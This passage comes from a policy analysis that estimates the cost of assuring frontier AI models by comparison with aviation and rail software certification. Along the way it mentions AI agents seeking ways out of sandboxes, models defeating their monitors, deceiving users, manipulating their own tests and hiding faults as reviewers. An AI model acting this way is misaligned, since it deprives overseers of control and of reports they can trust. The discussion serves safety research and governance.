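Neither estimate separates assurance from other work. An engineer who stops a model from cheating on coding tasks makes it both safer and more useful, so their salary could be counted as assurance or as other work. Developers could still report the items that are easy to separate: the share of compute spent on monitoring and safety tests, the hours spent on each safety case, payments to outside testers, and the number of days safety reviews delayed each release.

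## Applying the certification precedent to frontier AI

No developer publishes the full cost of assuring a frontier model, but the record of certified software gives a starting point for an estimate. The quantity to estimate is the assurance tax, the extra money, time and lost capability that assurance adds to a project. As a share of a company's total cost, the tax is

tax = s × (m − 1) + c + d

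Here s is the staff share of total cost, m is the cost multiplier for staff work, and c and d are the costs of added compute and delay, also as shares of total cost. If staff account for 30 per cent of the total, a multiplier of 1.5 adds 15 per cent and a multiplier of 5 adds 120 per cent, before counting added compute or delay.

### Staff and compute

A staff share of 30 per cent of costs was about right for 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $2.9 billion of its $9.7 billion on staff and other items that Epoch could not separate. The share fell to 14 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reported personnel costs of $4.8 billion for those months, and total costs were about $34 billion. That total is the sum of $33 billion in revenue, from Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning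 numbers*, and operating losses of $693 million for the first half, from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and $567 million for the third quarter, from the research firm Sacra.

That figure is too low, because Anthropic had not yet booked the cost of most of its employee share awards. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, the company would have recorded $2.9 billion for them if it had listed on 30 June. Including that sum raises the staff share to about 21 per cent.

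| Staff share of total cost | Added by a multiplier of 1.5 | Added by a multiplier of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (2025, including other items) | 15% | 120% |
| 14% (first nine months of 2026) | 7% | 56% |
| 21% (the same, with share awards) | 10.5% | 84% |

These sums apply the multiplier to everyone on the payroll, including sales staff and lawyers, so they overstate the cost of assuring software alone.

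Compute now costs more than staff, at $18.8 billion in the same nine months, or 55 per cent of the total. If Anthropic monitored all of its compute and this added 20 per cent to the compute bill, which is OpenAI's rate, total cost would rise by 11 per cent. That is an upper limit, because OpenAI's rate applies only to inference. Extra experiments could add more. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion in the first half, about 35 per cent of total cost. If safety evidence required 50 per cent more experiments, total cost would rise by about 17 per cent. Multiplying staff costs, which are 14 per cent of the total, by 1.5 would add less than half as much.

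Multipliers for certified software measure hours of human work, so they apply to a shrinking part of an AI company's budget. Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint. As models do more of the engineering, the cost of checking it will also move from salaries to compute.

### What a delay costs

The delay term depends on what competitors do in the meantime, so a company cannot calculate it from its own accounts. Harpia's fly-by-wire software took 54 months from conception to certification. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* puts the commercial life of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about five months, from August to December 2025. Nearly eleven models with that lifespan could follow one another in 54 months. An aviation certification timetable therefore cannot be applied directly to AI development, and most of Harpia's 54 months went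 on ordinary development rather than certification.

During GPT-5's five months, OpenAI earned about $6 billion from all its models and spent about $4 billion on inference and $1 billion on staff. Suppose a safety review had delayed GPT-5 by three months without delaying its successor. If every customer had left for those three months, OpenAI would have lost $3.6 billion of revenue and saved $2.4 billion on inference. The net loss of $1.2 billion is 24 per cent of what it spent on inference and staff over the five months. If one customer in ten had left, the loss would have been about 2.4 per cent. The lower figure is probably closer, because customers could have kept using older models.

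A formula for monetary cost can't include lost capability. METR measures capability by the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic put the recent doubling time at roughly four months. The table shows how many times longer an undelayed model's tasks would be than a delayed model's.

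| Delay | If task length doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 54 months | 11,600 | 210 |

The last row is too uncertain to use as a forecast, since no trend can be relied on for that long and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But even by the figures in the cautious column, a twelve-month delay would be a serious handicap for a company whose rivals do not wait.

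### Delaying one company or all of them

A company that waits three months to release a model can lose customers to rivals that overtake it, but if all companies wait, their order stays the same and each keeps most of its sales. More of the burden then falls on users, who get better models later, while researchers gain three months to study the existing models. Airliner makers already work under a shared requirement like this. They all have to satisfy the FAA and EASA, so none can undercut the others by skipping the safety evidence.

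In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also noted the company's claim that it will lose to rivals unless its models help build their successors. If that claim is right, a company that delays alone would fall behind its rivals by more than the length of the delay, because each model speeds up work on the next.

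A rule that applies to every developer still burdens small companies more. Suppose the documents, tools and specialists for a safety case cost $50 million a year whatever the developer's size. On Epoch AI's figures for 2025, scaled up to a full year where necessary, that would be 0.5 per cent of spending at Anthropic, 8 per cent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 12 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. Judging by avionics and rail signalling, smaller firms would then probably merge, withdraw or build on a larger company's model. The advantage of having old evidence should be smaller in AI, though, because a supplier can reuse the evidence for an avionics unit for decades, while much of the evidence about an AI model is out of date once its successor is released.

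### What may carry over

Grading effort by the consequences of failure is the most useful idea to borrow, but it needs adapting. An engineer can rate the ground-spoiler software because it has one job. A general-purpose model may write a poem for one user and manage a power company's network for another. Developers therefore grade models by what they could do, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra critical for cyber capabilities. Costs then rise with ability, because a more capable model crosses more thresholds. Regulators could also grade each use, so that a model with no tools would need less evidence than the same model with control of a network.

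Small trusted cores may also carry over, because much of what confines a model is ordinary software. Sandboxes, permission checks and tamper-proof logs have definite requirements, so engineers can review and test the code and sometimes prove it correct. If a tenth of Anthropic's staff effort went into such code and Solcept's strictest aviation factor, 7, applied only to that tenth, the staff term would be 0.14 × 0.1 × (7 − 1), or 8.4 per cent, compared with 84 per cent if the factor applied to all staff effort.

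The weak point of the precedent is that a model can work against its monitor. Terrain cannot deceive an F-16's ground collision system, but OpenAI's agents have looked for ways out of their sandboxes. Safety engineering mostly deals with accidents. According to Feakins and colleagues, engineers have historically kept safety cases separate from security cases, which deal with attackers, and combining the two has proved difficult. A monitor for an AI agent needs both a safety case and a security case.

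The 737 MAX showed how companies can behave near a costly threshold. An AI developer could train a model with slightly less compute than a legal limit, describe a new model as an update, or test too lightly to find a dangerous ability. Researchers could check for the first by plotting the training compute of released models. An unusual cluster just below the limit would suggest avoidance.

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* describes a criticism of the Common Criteria, under which vendors choose the laboratory that tests their product and may prefer one that is cheap, quick or lenient. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has the same incentive, which could weaken outside audits. A regulator could assign auditors instead, or have a second auditor repeat a random sample of the work.

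### Where the comparison breaks down

Rushby points out that DO-178B's objectives all concern whether the code is correct, meaning that it does what its requirements call for. A general-purpose language model has no requirements as complete as those for certified software. Even if a team traces the training program to a design and tests every line, the program may still produce a model that deceives its users.

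Standards for other autonomous machines have not solved this problem. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, found that most existing standards gave little guidance on autonomy or uncertainty. They also argued that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted as well as what it did. A car may break the speed limit because it has misread the limit or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash, and the two cases call for different remedies. A language model's written reasoning may explain its actions, but only if it reflects what actually led to them.

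Retraining undermines the change impact analysis that makes recertification affordable. The spoiler engineers can show that a new signal limit leaves most of the program untouched. Further training can alter most of a model's weights at once, and engineers cannot yet tell from the weights which behaviours are unchanged. They can reuse the sandbox and monitor and rerun the old tests automatically, but they cannot rely on the old results.

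Wider use also raises the standard of proof. Rushby gives a derivation of aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If the aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and none should occur in that time, each type of failure must occur less than once in a billion hours.

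The same reasoning gives a far stricter limit for AI agents. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run at least 33 million frontier agents at once. If they ran continuously, they would work about 290 billion hours a year. Keeping the expected number of catastrophes below one a decade would require a rate below one per 2.9 trillion hours, about 3,000 times stricter than aviation's limit. Most agents will do work that could never cause a catastrophe, so the real requirement would be looser. However, copies of the same model share the same faults, so a million hours from a million copies is much weaker evidence of safety than a million independent hours.

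Aviation standards also had time to mature because aircraft designs change slowly. DO-178C came almost 20 years after DO-178B. An AI standard written on that schedule would describe models no longer in use.

The multipliers can therefore predict only so much. A multiplier of 5 reflects the cost of requirements, reviews and tests that engineers already know how to do. An AI developer could use it to estimate the cost of that work, but not to judge whether the resulting system would be safe. If these methods do not work on learned systems, the cost of adequate assurance is unknown, and spending more on the same methods would not make the assurance adequate.

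### Safety cases or standards

Because there is no proven list of objectives for AI, many researchers favour safety cases, which let a developer choose its own argument and evidence. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out four arguments a developer could make:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Controls would stop it from causing one.
- It is trustworthy even though it could cause one.
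- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

The cost and schedule burden of showing that a model is safe could grow as models become more capable. Developers may need only capability tests for a weak model, but they need monitors as well for a stronger one. If a model could defeat its monitors, they need evidence about its intentions, which researchers do not yet know how to obtain reliably.

Rushby argues that an explicit safety case could give stronger assurance than a standard at lower cost, because the developer can leave out work that does nothing for the particular system. He also gives the opposing view, that a standard pools many people's experience and a developer working alone may fool itself. An independent review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

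Buhl and colleagues, who proposed safety cases for frontier AI, consider them more flexible than government rules but think rules are easier to enforce and cheaper to comply with, according to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a forum post that collects researchers' opinions. This is compatible with Rushby's claim about cost, because he was comparing safety cases with a demanding standard full of detailed objectives, and a simple rule, such as a duty to report incidents, costs less than either. For AI, cheap rules are available mainly for reporting and documentation, which do not by themselves make a model safe.

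Feakins and colleagues argue that most safety cases for frontier AI use the name but not the method. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Those for frontier AI mostly argue, at release, that tests have found nothing wrong. Unless AI developers adopt the techniques that worked in other industries, the success of safety cases there is no reason to expect them to work in AI. The proposal would move costs earlier, since managers would have to weigh hazards before choosing the training data or the model's architecture. OpenAI's safety cases for training runs partly follow this approach.

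Some researchers also want a safety case to include probabilities for its claims. That would let a regulator compare the claimed risk with a limit, as aviation does. But aviation starts from measured accident rates and known hardware failure rates, while a probability for a new kind of AI catastrophe would rest largely on judgement.

Critics object to the effort that safety cases take as well as to the method. Although Clymer helped develop the framework, he told the post's author that safety cases in industries such as nuclear power run to hundreds of pages and go through slow reviews, and that publishing them for AI is more work than it is worth. He prefers risk reports, in which a company describes the dangers it has found. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that writing a safety case pushes researchers into arguing that a model is safe. He doubts that companies could make a strong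 case for very capable AI within four years, or that a company that failed to make one would slow down on its own. His colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks researchers spend too much time on scenarios in which companies accept costly precautions.

The pauses of 2026 are only weak evidence against these critics. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work at real cost, but only for days or weeks, and the critics' doubts are about delays of years.

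Other researchers look to the institutions around certification. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that scholars study the FAA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models for an AI regulator. They also study nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident, usually up to a limit and with compulsory insurance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on aviation software for documentation and outside validation. These ideas may transfer better than the engineering methods, because a regulator can investigate accidents, protect people who report faults and assign responsibility without a complete specification of the system. Rushby attributes aviation's safety record partly to its thorough accident investigations.

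Even in aviation, experts disagree about how much the standards themselves contribute to safety. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* quotes a critic who calls belief in their effectiveness "superstition, not science or engineering". An AI regulator that copied DO-178C's objectives without the culture and institutions around them could therefore be copying the less useful part.

### Whether AI can make assurance cheap

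AI models may reduce the cost of assurance by doing the work. They already write proofs at a fraction of the former price, and could also draft requirements, generate tests and search for faults in other models. In Clymer's proposal, a developer would start with a system it has good reason to trust on certain tasks and ask it to build and vouch for a slightly more capable one, which would do the same for the next. He thinks this could make developers more than 90 per cent confident that a superintelligent system was safe.

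The result depends on every step. If each of ten steps is 99 per cent reliable and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 90 per cent. At 95 per cent a step, it is about 60 per cent. The steps are unlikely to be independent, because a first system that deceived its developers could corrupt all the later ones. Clymer's argument assumes that the first system is not manipulating its own tests, which is one of the hardest things to establish.

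Human reviewers will not be able to check all the code that frontier AI developers produce. According to Mint, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, the figure is now 4,500, and a colleague who reads 200 lines an hour would need more than 22 hours to review one day's work. Unless AI systems do most of the reviewing, most of the code will go unreviewed.

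Some evidence from AI reviewers needs little trust because an engineer can rerun it, such as a machine-checked proof or a test that exposes a fault. A model's report that it found no sign of deception needs more trust, because the reader can't tell whether the model missed a fault or hid one. Clymer suggests using a variety of models whose faults are unlikely to coincide, which resembles the independence that DO-178C requires of human reviewers. However, models trained on similar data by similar methods may miss the same faults. Developers could measure this overlap by planting known faults in models and recording which ones each reviewer misses. If the overlap is large, paying for a second AI reviewer adds little assurance.
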